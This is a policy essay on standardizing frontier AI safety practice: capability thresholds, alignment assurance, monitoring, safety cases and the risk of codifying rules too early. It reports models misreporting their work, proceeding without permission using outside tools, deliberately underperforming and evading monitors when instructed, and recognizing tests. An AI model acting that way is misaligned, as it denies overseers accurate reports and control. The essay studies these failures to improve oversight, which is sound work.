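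Readers also can't tell from the label what the company will do next. Two days after announcing the Critical classification, OpenAI began giving selected organizations access to a version of Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests.

### Revised thresholds and a withdrawn pledge

Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research twice in less than five months. In February 2026, the threshold referred to compressing two years of past AI progress into one, which could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. In April, Anthropic specified the first meaning. In July, it added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would be much slower without AI tools.

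For example, suppose researchers used to achieve the equivalent of a ninefold increase in training resources each year. Without AI tools they would now achieve only a threefold increase, but with the tools they still achieve a ninefold one. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, because it would take two years of threefold increases to achieve a ninefold increase. But overall progress is no faster than before, so the model would not cross the July threshold. Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Even before these changes, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out its earlier research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

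The threshold for the most serious biological threats has changed too. In 2025, a model crossed it if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, for instance by speeding up its existing work. Under the July 2026 version, a model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model that made a state's scientists twice as fast but could not replace their best specialist would probably cross the 2025 threshold but not the 2026 one.

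Anthropic says it revised the threshold to match the threat better, and the new version may well do so. But calling a model "below the threshold" can mean different things in different years, so a developer should have to name the version it used and, ideally, also report the result under the previous one.

Anthropic has also changed what follows when a model crosses a threshold. It had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 policy replaced that commitment with a plan for the company and more ambitious recommendations for the industry. For novel chemical and biological weapons, the company plans protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more kinds of use. Its recommendation for the industry would probably require security at about RAND's SL4.

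Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that cross its automated research threshold. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. A single competitor close behind with weak safety measures would release Anthropic from both commitments.

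Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. Other companies also allow exceptions based on what their competitors do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI may adjust its safeguard requirements if another company releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce it. Google says that following its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

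The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance, but thinks it broke promises that others had relied on and made future coordination harder. A company can still pause without a binding pledge. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November. A standard would matter most when a company did not want to pause.

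### Training compute as a substitute

Lawmakers need a rule that lets a company determine whether a law covers its model before anyone has tested it. They often base the rule on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in its systemic-risk category, though the European Commission can also designate other models. SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶.

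A developer can estimate training compute in advance by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. With 17 trillion tokens, it would be just above. The rule is easy to apply, but the extra data alone would hardly make a safe model dangerous.

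De Mooy calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk", partly because training methods improve. Suppose developers need only a third as much compute each year to reach the same level of ability. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, so it would fall below both legal thresholds despite being just as capable.

Further training can also add important abilities with little compute. SB 53 counts the operations used in later fine-tuning, but this makes little difference in such cases.

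Compute is therefore more useful for deciding who has to test and report than for deciding which models are dangerous. A standard could specify how to count it, including whether to count the operations used to generate synthetic training data. An assessor could check the count against a company's computing records.

### A government review with secret criteria

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, directs a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to design a process in which developers voluntarily give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The NSA's director decides which models the process covers.

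According to De Mooy, the framework was due in the first week of August, and the White House had said it would keep the framework secret. For the first eight weeks, the government had worked without published criteria or timelines. During that period, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 for two weeks. About 100 organizations had approved access, but the government had not published how it chose them.

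The government may know more about real attackers than a standards committee does, so its secret threshold could be better than a public one. But a developer can't plan for a threshold it can't see, and an outside assessor can't check whether officials apply it consistently.

De Mooy accepts that some test details should remain classified, but wants the government to publish what triggers a review. The US government has done this in its export rules for decades, publishing limits such as the length of encryption keys while keeping its assessment methods secret. A standard could similarly define a public trigger for review and leave the tests to the government.

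### Smaller abilities and explicit risk limits

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes replacing broad thresholds with a shared list of precursory capabilities, the simpler skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. To carry out a cyberattack on its own, for instance, a model may have to find a flaw, write code to exploit it, and move through the victim's network. A committee might find it easier to agree on tests for these skills than on the meaning of "meaningful assistance".

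A missing skill is stronger evidence of safety when a model acts without help than when a human attacker uses the model. A model that cannot find a security flaw can't, on its own, complete an attack that depends on finding one. But a person who already knows of a flaw can still use the model for the rest of the attack.

Pistillo acknowledges that experts might disagree about the list, that it would need frequent updates, and that ISO standards are slow to write. He suggests starting with the parts experts agree on, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, and then passing the result to a standards body. SERT, a consortium's standard that later became part of an ISO/IEC standard, is a precedent. A partial list would be useful for comparing reports, as long as nobody treated it as a complete list of dangers.

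A more ambitious proposal is to set limits on risk itself, as some other industries do. Ziosi and colleagues cite the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Under a common safety principle, operators should reduce risks between such limits as far as reasonably practicable.

A similar limit for AI would require much more information than a capability test provides. Suppose that 100 people a year would try to use a model in a biological attack, and that it raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. We would then expect a successful attack once in 100 years instead of once in 1,000. If 1,000 people a year tried with the model's help, we would expect one every ten years. Nobody knows the number of attempts or the chances of success well enough to certify that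 a model stays below such a limit.

Developers could still publish their estimates and the assumptions behind them. A standard could also require a safety margin, so that developers act before tests show that a model has clearly crossed the threshold. The EU Code already calls for one, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out. The size of the margin would have to be a judgement for now, because it depends on how much the tests might miss and how much the model could improve after release.

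### Is a rough common threshold better than none?

Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge is also an argument for a common threshold. If each company's willingness to delay depends on its competitors, a rule that applies to all of them could reduce the disadvantage of delaying. Anthropic thinks third parties should probably decide which developers must show that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are adequate. But it says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

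Whether a rough threshold is good enough depends on what it triggers. If crossing it means a developer must notify a regulator, test further and bring in an outside assessor, setting the threshold too low will mostly waste time and money. Setting it too high is more dangerous, especially if a developer can cite a result below it as permission to release a model.

A first standard could therefore set a few common triggers for extra scrutiny, while leaving companies free to act earlier and governments free to impose stricter limits. It could also require each developer to report how its models compare with other leading developers' thresholds, or explain why it cannot tell. For example, OpenAI would have to assess its models against Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons, and Anthropic its models against OpenAI's cyber levels. Companies could do this without first agreeing on whose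 thresholds are right.

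## Can assurance that a model is aligned be standardized?

Unlike capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, alignment assurance concerns what it will do when it has the chance to cause harm, for example with access to a company's code and passwords. A developer would have to show that the model acts as intended in situations no test covered, even if it can tell tests from ordinary use.

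Testing alone cannot show that a model is aligned. If a model completes 3,000 randomly chosen test tasks without misbehaving, we can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks of the same kind. If customers gave it 10 million such tasks a day, that would still allow up to 10,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in other tasks, which may not be true if it can recognize tests.

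### Four kinds of evidence

Developers therefore combine several kinds of evidence. Each supports a limited inference and depends on an assumption that could be false.

| Evidence | What it can support | Assumption that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | The model behaves well in situations like the tested ones | It behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test |
| Written reasoning | The model is not planning harm in the steps it writes down | Those steps reflect how it really decides |
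| Interpretability | No known internal sign of deception appears | Researchers have found the right signs and understood them |
| Monitoring in use | Staff will stop misbehaviour before it does much damage | Monitors recognize it and staff act in time |

Behavioural tests are the easiest to run, but they mostly cover failures that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. When staff began using it, it failed in new ways that the company's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on these failures, and later restored limited access. The new tests should catch the same failures if they recur, but they probably won't catch unfamiliar ones.

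A good result may also no longer hold after somebody changes the model. The Frontier Model Forum reports that training on dozens of harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo a model's safety training. The Forum considers it an open question whether current methods can reliably give a model goals that persist.

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

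Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity, so they depend less on what the model writes. For instance, they can train a classifier to recognize patterns that accompany deception. But the classifier learns from known examples and may miss unfamiliar kinds of deception.

OpenAI's monitoring combines several of these methods. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern emerging. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system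 adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

An assessor could check those response times from logs. The response times support a claim that a long attack would not go unnoticed for days, but they are little help against a single irreversible action that takes a minute.

### Better behaviour and less readable reasoning

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did better on behavioural tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its reasoning was harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information and better at controlling what it wrote. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on OpenAI's measure of that control, up from 16.1%.

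When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI emphasizes that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. These tests show that Astra can do so, but they provide little evidence of how often it would do so unprompted.

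The two results are hard to interpret together because a fall in flags indicates better behaviour only if the monitors still catch about the same share of misbehaviour. If Sol and Astra each misbehaved 100 times, and monitors caught 80 of Sol's attempts but only 40 of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags without behaving any better. There is no evidence that this happened, and OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra.

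Both results come from OpenAI itself. OpenAI later ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had got worse in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe (quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

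This decision also rested on internal tests, where a failure is easier to interpret than a pass. If a model deceives users in a test, then it can deceive users, unless the test or its grading is faulty, but a model that passes may be honest or may have recognized the test. A standard could therefore require a developer to fix or explain certain failures before release, without treating a pass as proof of alignment.

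A rule like that would need to guard against easy tests, because a developer that searches less thoroughly finds fewer failures. It should also require new tests after a developer repairs a model. OpenAI, for example, hopes to build future models by further training the same base model that GPT-6.1 uses. If that training only taught a model to avoid the failures in the old tests, repeating those tests would not reveal the problem.

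### A common rule on monitorability

Several researchers want the industry to agree to keep models' reasoning readable. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts objected to Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. This lets a model do more of its work without writing anything down. The experts worried less about Astra than about competitors taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

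OpenAI's research leaders have since agreed that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said so while defending the dismissal of three researchers who had worked on the problem. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, but the researchers dispute this.

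In a post reported on 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards that would require companies to show adequate safeguards before their models pass set capability levels. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the requirements for the first level would focus on monitorability. The levels would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

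Some rules about training seem closer to being ready for standards than a minimum monitorability score. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see a model's written reasoning during training. Otherwise, the graders might reward reasoning that looks harmless, and the model could learn to write that kind of reasoning regardless of what it does. An assessor could check the training code to see whether a developer followed this rule.

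A minimum score would similarly tempt the developer to train the model until its reasoning looked readable to the official monitor. The score would also depend on which monitor read the reasoning. OpenAI has published its monitorability tests, so companies could start by reporting results on those tests and naming the monitor they used.

Trade secrets make even this difficult to verify. Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems, but its employees may not share model architectures with them. An outsider who cannot see the architecture might be unable to tell whether a new design moves more of the reasoning out of sight. A standard could require developers to disclose such a change without publishing the full design.

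### A worked safety case

A safety case combines separate pieces of evidence in one argument. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and others have since adopted it, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York.

A case needs a main claim with a clear scope, such as "this model will not secretly work against its developer while employees use it for coding". The main claim depends on smaller ones. In November 2026, OpenAI engaged Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, to assess four claims that could support it. The claims below come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and the other columns illustrate how a case might handle them.

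| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | A model is less likely to learn behaviour that training never rewarded | Reviews of training tasks, grading and flagged behaviour | Reviewers may have missed a faulty task |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | If determined testers cannot produce it, it should be rare in ordinary work | Red-teaming and other tests | The model may recognize the tests |
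| The model has not attempted subversion in internal use | Future work will resemble past work | Logs of employees' use | New tasks may offer new opportunities |
| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | Complicated sabotage takes planning, which leaves traces | Trials in which testers tell the model to evade monitors | In such trials, Astra sometimes succeeded |

Writing the case this way shows that the second and third claims depend on the fourth. Suppose monitors find no attempted subversion in 100,000 internal tasks. If they would catch 90% of attempts, we could be about 95% confident that the model makes fewer than one attempt per 30,000 tasks. If they would catch only 10%, the limit at the same confidence would be about one attempt per 3,300 tasks. If nobody knows what share they would catch, the result can't tell us how low the rate is.

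Apollo's team of six has four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Readers may therefore see a verdict on one of the four claims without seeing all the evidence for it.

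OpenAI engaged three other organizations at the same time. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, which will have access to safety case documents, will examine how good the company's alignment tests are. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

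### OpenAI's call for cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour appears at each level of capability.

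Its guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers would check whether training tasks reward cheating, track whether models recognize when they are being tested, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity. A run would pause automatically if staff did not acknowledge a priority alert in time.

The guidelines also add a procedure for disagreement, according to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A colleague writes a dissent that looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts its plan for pausing the affected training.

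Most of this procedure could go into a standard soon. As with other governance rules, an assessor could check the records but not whether the decision was good. All the reviewers also work for a company that wants to finish its model.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, although OpenAI said in November that it also requires a safety review before a model advances to internal or external use. Thezvi considers the guidelines a large improvement but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He also wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. Without such a rule, a developer could write in a safety case that a model had caused no incidents when it had tried to misbehave and failed.

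### The form of the argument and the strength of the evidence

A standard for the form of a safety case would require a developer to state its main claim, the supporting claims, the argument and evidence for each, the known doubts, and the events that would invalidate the case. Engineers already have notations for drawing such arguments. Even checking that these parts are present would catch real faults. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published sketch of an AI safety case for linking evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two.

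A standard for sufficient evidence would have to specify how rare subversion must be, how many attempts monitors must catch, and how realistic the tests must be. OpenAI wants international standards to provide "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Such definitions would help buyers and regulators compare companies. But nobody has yet shown how much a given test result should raise our confidence that a model will behave well in an unfamiliar situation, so a committee that set a minimum now would have to guess.

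Feakins and colleagues also oppose proposals by some AI researchers to turn safety cases into fixed rules. Industries that use safety cases generally set a goal and let each operator make its own argument that it has met the goal. A rule that prescribed the same argument for every model would remove the flexibility that makes the method useful. Their objection is weaker against a common layout that leaves the argument to the developer.

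Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Engineers update a safety case from early design until they retire the system. In much of the AI literature, a safety case is instead an argument, made once a model is finished, that tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their design. Bird-strike tests are only one part of the argument that an engine is safe. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this criticism by requiring a safety case during training.

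### Is even the form premature?

Sceptics can reasonably argue that a formal layout would lend authority to weak evidence, just as a complete model report can make a poor test look credible. Safety engineers call a safety case "paper safety" if it only confirms what a company had already decided. An official who receives 200 pages of numbered claims may think the evidence for alignment is comparable to the evidence that a reactor is safe. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development.

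This concern is a good reason not to certify that a model is aligned. It is a weaker reason not to standardize the form of alignment claims, because companies publish them anyway. OpenAI has told customers that Astra is "better aligned" than its predecessor. A required table would at least have included the drop in monitorability next to that claim, with an explanation of how the drop affects the number of flags.

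As with thresholds, the risk depends on how the document is used. A persuasive case could do serious damage if it counted as permission to release a model or gave a presumption of conformity, but much less if it only informed regulators and outside assessors. A first standard should therefore cover only the layout and state that a complete case is not evidence that the model is safe. It might also avoid the name "safety case". Feakins and colleagues think developers who don't adopt the methods behind safety cases should describe what they are doing differently.

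The form could also help researchers learn which evidence deserves trust. It could require a developer to predict, before release, how often its monitors will find serious misbehaviour in the first three months, and then to publish the actual figure with an estimate of how much the monitors miss. If predictions based on a certain kind of test were repeatedly wrong by a factor of ten, a committee would have good reason not to accept that test as sufficient.

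## What happens when an unsettled practice is codified too early?

Suppose a committee accepted an alignment test as sufficient evidence, and researchers later found that its predictions were usually wrong. Companies might have to keep using the test for years, because contracts, laws, software and auditors would still depend on the published rule. This has happened in information security with password rules and with the certification of encryption software.

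### How a weak rule persists

The committee first has to revise the standard. An ISO text takes 18 to 36 months, and members whose products rely on the old test may object to changing it. People involved in AI standards told Roberts and Ziosi that newcomers sometimes reopen questions the others had nearly settled.

A new edition of a standard doesn't change the contracts and laws that cite the old one by date, so somebody has to amend each of them. Software companies have also built the old edition's test into their products, and trainers have taught it to staff, so a company that does nothing will keep using it.

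A standard can keep an old rule in use even if nobody involved believes in it. Assessors compare what a company does with what the standard requires, so a company that switches to a better test may fail its audit or have to argue for an exception. It also takes a legal risk, because if something goes wrong it has to justify its own choice, while a company that followed the standard can cite it in its defence. In the EU, departing from a harmonised standard also means losing the presumption of conformity.

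### Passwords that expire every 90 days

For decades, many organizations made people change their passwords every few months (expiry) and mix capitals, digits and symbols (composition). Expiry was meant to lock out anyone who had stolen the old password. Many people also thought 90 days was too short for an attacker to find a password by trying every combination.

Many of these rules come from advice NIST published in 2003. Its author, William Burr, later called it outdated and even harmful, according to G DATA's *Changing passwords regularly damages security* (2020).

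In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) published the first measurement they knew of how well password expiry keeps out someone who has the old password. They used password histories from more than 7,700 closed accounts at their university, which had forced people to change passwords. Their program tried small changes to an old password, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2". It found the new password for 41% of accounts when it could make many guesses, in under three seconds each on average, and for 17% when it could make only a few. Expiry still hindered this attack on the other accounts, but it annoyed users and led some to write their passwords down.

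| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | NIST publishes the advice behind many password rules |
| 2010 | Zhang and colleagues measure how easily attackers can guess the next password |
| 2016 or 2017 | NIST begins to advise against expiry |
| 2020 | Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, drops its recommendation of expiry |
| 2023 | 45% of companies in a German survey still use expiry |
| 2025 | NIST's final guidelines prohibit both expiry and composition rules |

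Sources disagree about when NIST changed its advice. *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (Gerlitz, Häring et al., 2023) gives 2016, while the blog post *If your organisation still requires users to change passwords periodically* (jpluimers, 2025) gives 2017, perhaps because a draft came before the final text. By then, more research had challenged the old rules. One review, *Revisiting Password Rules* (Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2016), questioned how well they protect accounts from real attacks.

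NIST at first only discouraged password expiry, using the words "SHOULD NOT". Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) use "SHALL NOT", so an organization must drop expiry to conform. This prohibition came 15 years after the first measurement. Organizations must still force a change if there is evidence that a password has been compromised. The guidelines replace composition rules with a minimum of 15 characters for a password used alone and a check against a list of common or stolen passwords.

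Other bodies took longer to change their rules. In May 2019, *On Password Expiration* (m33x, 2019) listed the BSI and the payment card industry's standard, PCI DSS, as still in favour of expiry. The BSI changed its position in 2020. Companies can use its rules to obtain an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which lasts three years with yearly audits, so companies certified this way should have adopted the change by early 2023.

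That January, Gerlitz and colleagues surveyed 80 people responsible for logins at German companies, and 45% said their company still made passwords expire. The true share may be higher, because the researchers recruited participants through the BSI's newsletter. Five participants cited official requirements and three cited customers. One company was trying to drop expiry but still had to convince its auditor.

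The BSI's practical advice in 2023 still suggested mixing types of character, which NIST now forbids organisations from requiring. For accounts that use only a password, PCI DSS still requires either a password change every 90 days or continuous analysis of accounts for signs of misuse. The PCI Security Standards Council says neither is necessary with multi-factor login. A company that wants to follow both NIST and PCI DSS must therefore use continuous analysis or multi-factor login instead of making passwords expire.

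Even people who want to follow the latest advice may not know what it is. In *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, Hickford (2024) told NIST that many security professionals he had worked with still thought the agency recommended password expiry.

### Patched software that loses its certificate

US federal agencies must protect their data with cryptographic modules that comply with a standard called FIPS 140. These modules are the hardware or software that encrypts and signs data. After a laboratory tests a module, NIST issues a certificate that names the exact version and the test environment.

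Suppose somebody finds a security flaw in version 3.1 of a cryptographic module, which is certified, and the vendor fixes it in version 3.2. As NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016) explains, the old version keeps its certificate and the new one has none. An agency must use certified modules and fix known flaws, but it can't do both until version 3.2 has passed its tests.

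The rule is reasonable because a fix can introduce a new mistake, and NIST can only vouch for code that a laboratory has tested. But NIST strongly recommends installing the fix first and having a laboratory test it soon afterwards. It also has a faster process for fixes to publicly reported flaws.

FedRAMP (2025) adopted a similar policy for cloud services. It generally prefers a patched module without a certificate to a certified one with a known flaw, unless other protections already deal with the flaw. A provider that follows this route must submit new major versions for testing within six months of release and tell agencies which versions it uses, so they can judge the risk.

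These changes make it easier to install a fix, but do not remove the queue for certificates. FedRAMP (2026) reported that 285 modules were under review in July 2026 and another 234 were in laboratory tests. Certificates under the older edition, FIPS 140-2, were due to move to "historical" status on 21 September. A provider whose replacement was still in the queue could keep the old module or switch to the new one early, but had to record an open vulnerability either way.

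A similar change in July 2022 moved many modules to historical status, according to FedRAMP's *Status of Crypto Modules in Historical Status* (2022). This happened even though NIST had published the new requirements more than four years earlier.

### Which frontier practices could freeze?

A certificate for one version of an AI model could cause the same problem as FIPS 140. Suppose an assessor certifies a model together with its misuse filter, and a week later someone finds a prompt that gets around the filter. The developer can block the prompt within a day, but the certificate covers only the old filter. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees warned that certificates for constantly changing models might soon lose their value, and thought certifying the organization might be better.

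Other practices could freeze in different ways:

| Practice | Rule that could freeze | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | A named benchmark or harness | Developers keep running a test that no longer measures the danger |
| Capability thresholds | A fixed score or amount of training compute | The rule misses cheaper models that are just as dangerous |
| Alignment assurance | A minimum score from a named monitor | Developers train models to look readable to that monitor |
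| Weight security | A named security chip | Companies keep using the chip after someone breaks it |
| Model reports | A fixed list of fields | Reports omit new facts unless developers add them voluntarily |

The last of these would do the least damage, because a developer can add a field without breaking the rule.

### A benchmark standard from 2025

Suppose a standards body had published a standard in June 2025 that required stronger safeguards for any model that scored above 90% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified or had a time horizon above 24 hours on METR's tasks. Both limits might have seemed reasonable at the time.

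OpenAI's February 2026 audit would have undermined the first limit. Because of the faulty checks, a model could have solved every problem and still scored below 90%, while one that had memorized the expected answers could have scored above 90%. The standard might therefore have required stronger safeguards for the less capable model.

The other limit would have been hard to apply by June, when METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol fell above or below 24 hours depending on how METR counted cheating. Unless the committee had foreseen this dispute, OpenAI could have reported the lowest figure and stayed under the limit. METR's tasks also could not reliably measure such long time horizons, so nobody could have been sure whether a model had exceeded the limit.

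If the committee had started a revision right after the audit, the new edition would have appeared between August 2027 and February 2029. In December 2026, the faulty 2025 edition would still have been in force. Auditors would have been checking scores against it, and any contract that cited it would still have required it.

Developers could fairly easily have kept running the old tests alongside better ones. The harm would have come from treating the results as proof of compliance. A developer whose model stayed under both limits could have claimed that it did not need stronger safeguards. A regulator who thought the model was dangerous would then have had to argue against an official standard.

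### The case for writing rules early

The password case also gives supporters of early standards some good arguments. Password expiry was common long before 2003, so NIST's advice did not create the habit. In the 2023 survey, 17 participants said their companies kept expiry for security reasons, more than the number who cited customers, official requirements and internal policy combined. Some of them may have learned from older standards that expiry improves security, but they were not keeping the rule just to satisfy an auditor.

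Bad practice can also persist when no current rule requires it. Gerlitz and colleagues give the example of MD5, a method of scrambling passwords for storage. It was clear by 2008 that MD5 was broken, but when a 2019 study asked freelance developers to write code for storing passwords, over 20% still used it.

A written rule at least gives people one document to correct. In 2019, a third of the German companies in the survey required a new password every 90 days. By 2023, three years after the BSI changed its text, only 6% did. The survey can't prove that the new text caused the whole drop, but an unwritten habit probably wouldn't have changed faster.

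People can also learn from early rules how to write better ones. Zhang and colleagues could measure how well expiry worked because a university had imposed it on thousands of people and kept the records. FedRAMP learned from years of cloud assessments that its certification rules could discourage providers from fixing flaws. A committee that waits to write a rule until it understands everything gets no such information about how the rule works in practice.

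Waiting may also leave a law without the standards it depends on. Paskov and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the EU had required tests of the most capable models although no standards existed for doing them well. Developers would have kept releasing models while a committee looked for the perfect test. Even a mediocre common test might have caught a careless developer that would otherwise have done no testing.

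### When is an early rule worth the risk?

The effect of codifying a practice too early depends largely on how fast the committee can correct a mistake. Suppose researchers find a serious fault 12 months after each new edition of a testing standard. If a revision takes 18 months, the standard contains a known fault for 18 of every 30 months, or 60% of the time. If it takes two months, the share falls to 2 of every 14 months, or about 14%. ISO and IEC have faster procedures than their usual ones, but Roberts and Ziosi warn that the reduced scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the process.

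Whether the rule names a method or a goal also matters. PCI DSS lists the 90-day password change as one way to meet its goal that an undetected stolen password "cannot be used indefinitely" (quoted in WithPCI's *If passwords/passphrases are used as the only authentication factor for user access*). A company can show that it meets the goal in another way, so it can adopt a better method without waiting for a new edition. Paskov and colleagues also propose goals for AI tests, such as results that other evaluators can reproduce and that hold outside the test.

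However, a goal does not automatically get rid of bad methods. The BSI's main text only requires passwords that are usable and hard to guess, yet many German companies still demanded several types of character. Goals also leave more to the assessor. If the 2025 standard had required "a suitable test of long programming tasks", developers could have dropped SWE-bench Verified as soon as the audit appeared, but they could also have chosen an easier test.

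Laws and contracts can avoid some of the delay by referring to the latest edition of a standard. NIST's password guidelines do this for cryptographic strength, so NIST can raise the minimum (112 bits in 2025) without revising the guidelines. Doing the same for AI tests would give a good deal of power to whoever maintains the list of tests, and companies would need notice before a change took effect.

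A standard that names a test should also let a developer replace that test when someone finds a serious fault in it, as long as the developer gives its reasons and reports both results where possible. An assessor could check the replacement afterwards, much as laboratories check patched cryptographic modules. If the standard allows this and has a maintainer who can act within a few months, an early rule seems better than none. Otherwise, a committee should not name a test, especially if passing it gives a presumption of conformity.

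If a government needs a rule before these arrangements exist, it could make the rule expire after 18 months unless somebody reviews the evidence and renews it. A late review might leave the government without a rule for a while, but nobody would have to keep following a bad test while a committee worked on a replacement.

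## When does a certified minimum displace better practice?

A standard can make AI less safe even if every rule in it is sound and up to date. Suppose a careful developer tests each model for six weeks before release, and a new standard requires two. The developer may keep testing for six weeks, or it may decide that two are enough. If all the developers that did more cut back to the requirement, the minimum becomes the most that anyone does, an effect called a compliance ceiling. Revising the standard faster would not prevent this, because the standard contains no mistake to correct.

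### Three developers and a minimum of five

Suppose three developers score 2, 4 and 8 on a ten-point safety scale. A certified minimum of 5 takes effect, and all three end up at 5. The average rises from 4.7 to 5, so a regulator that looked only at the average would report a small success, even though the best developer's score fell from 8 to 5.

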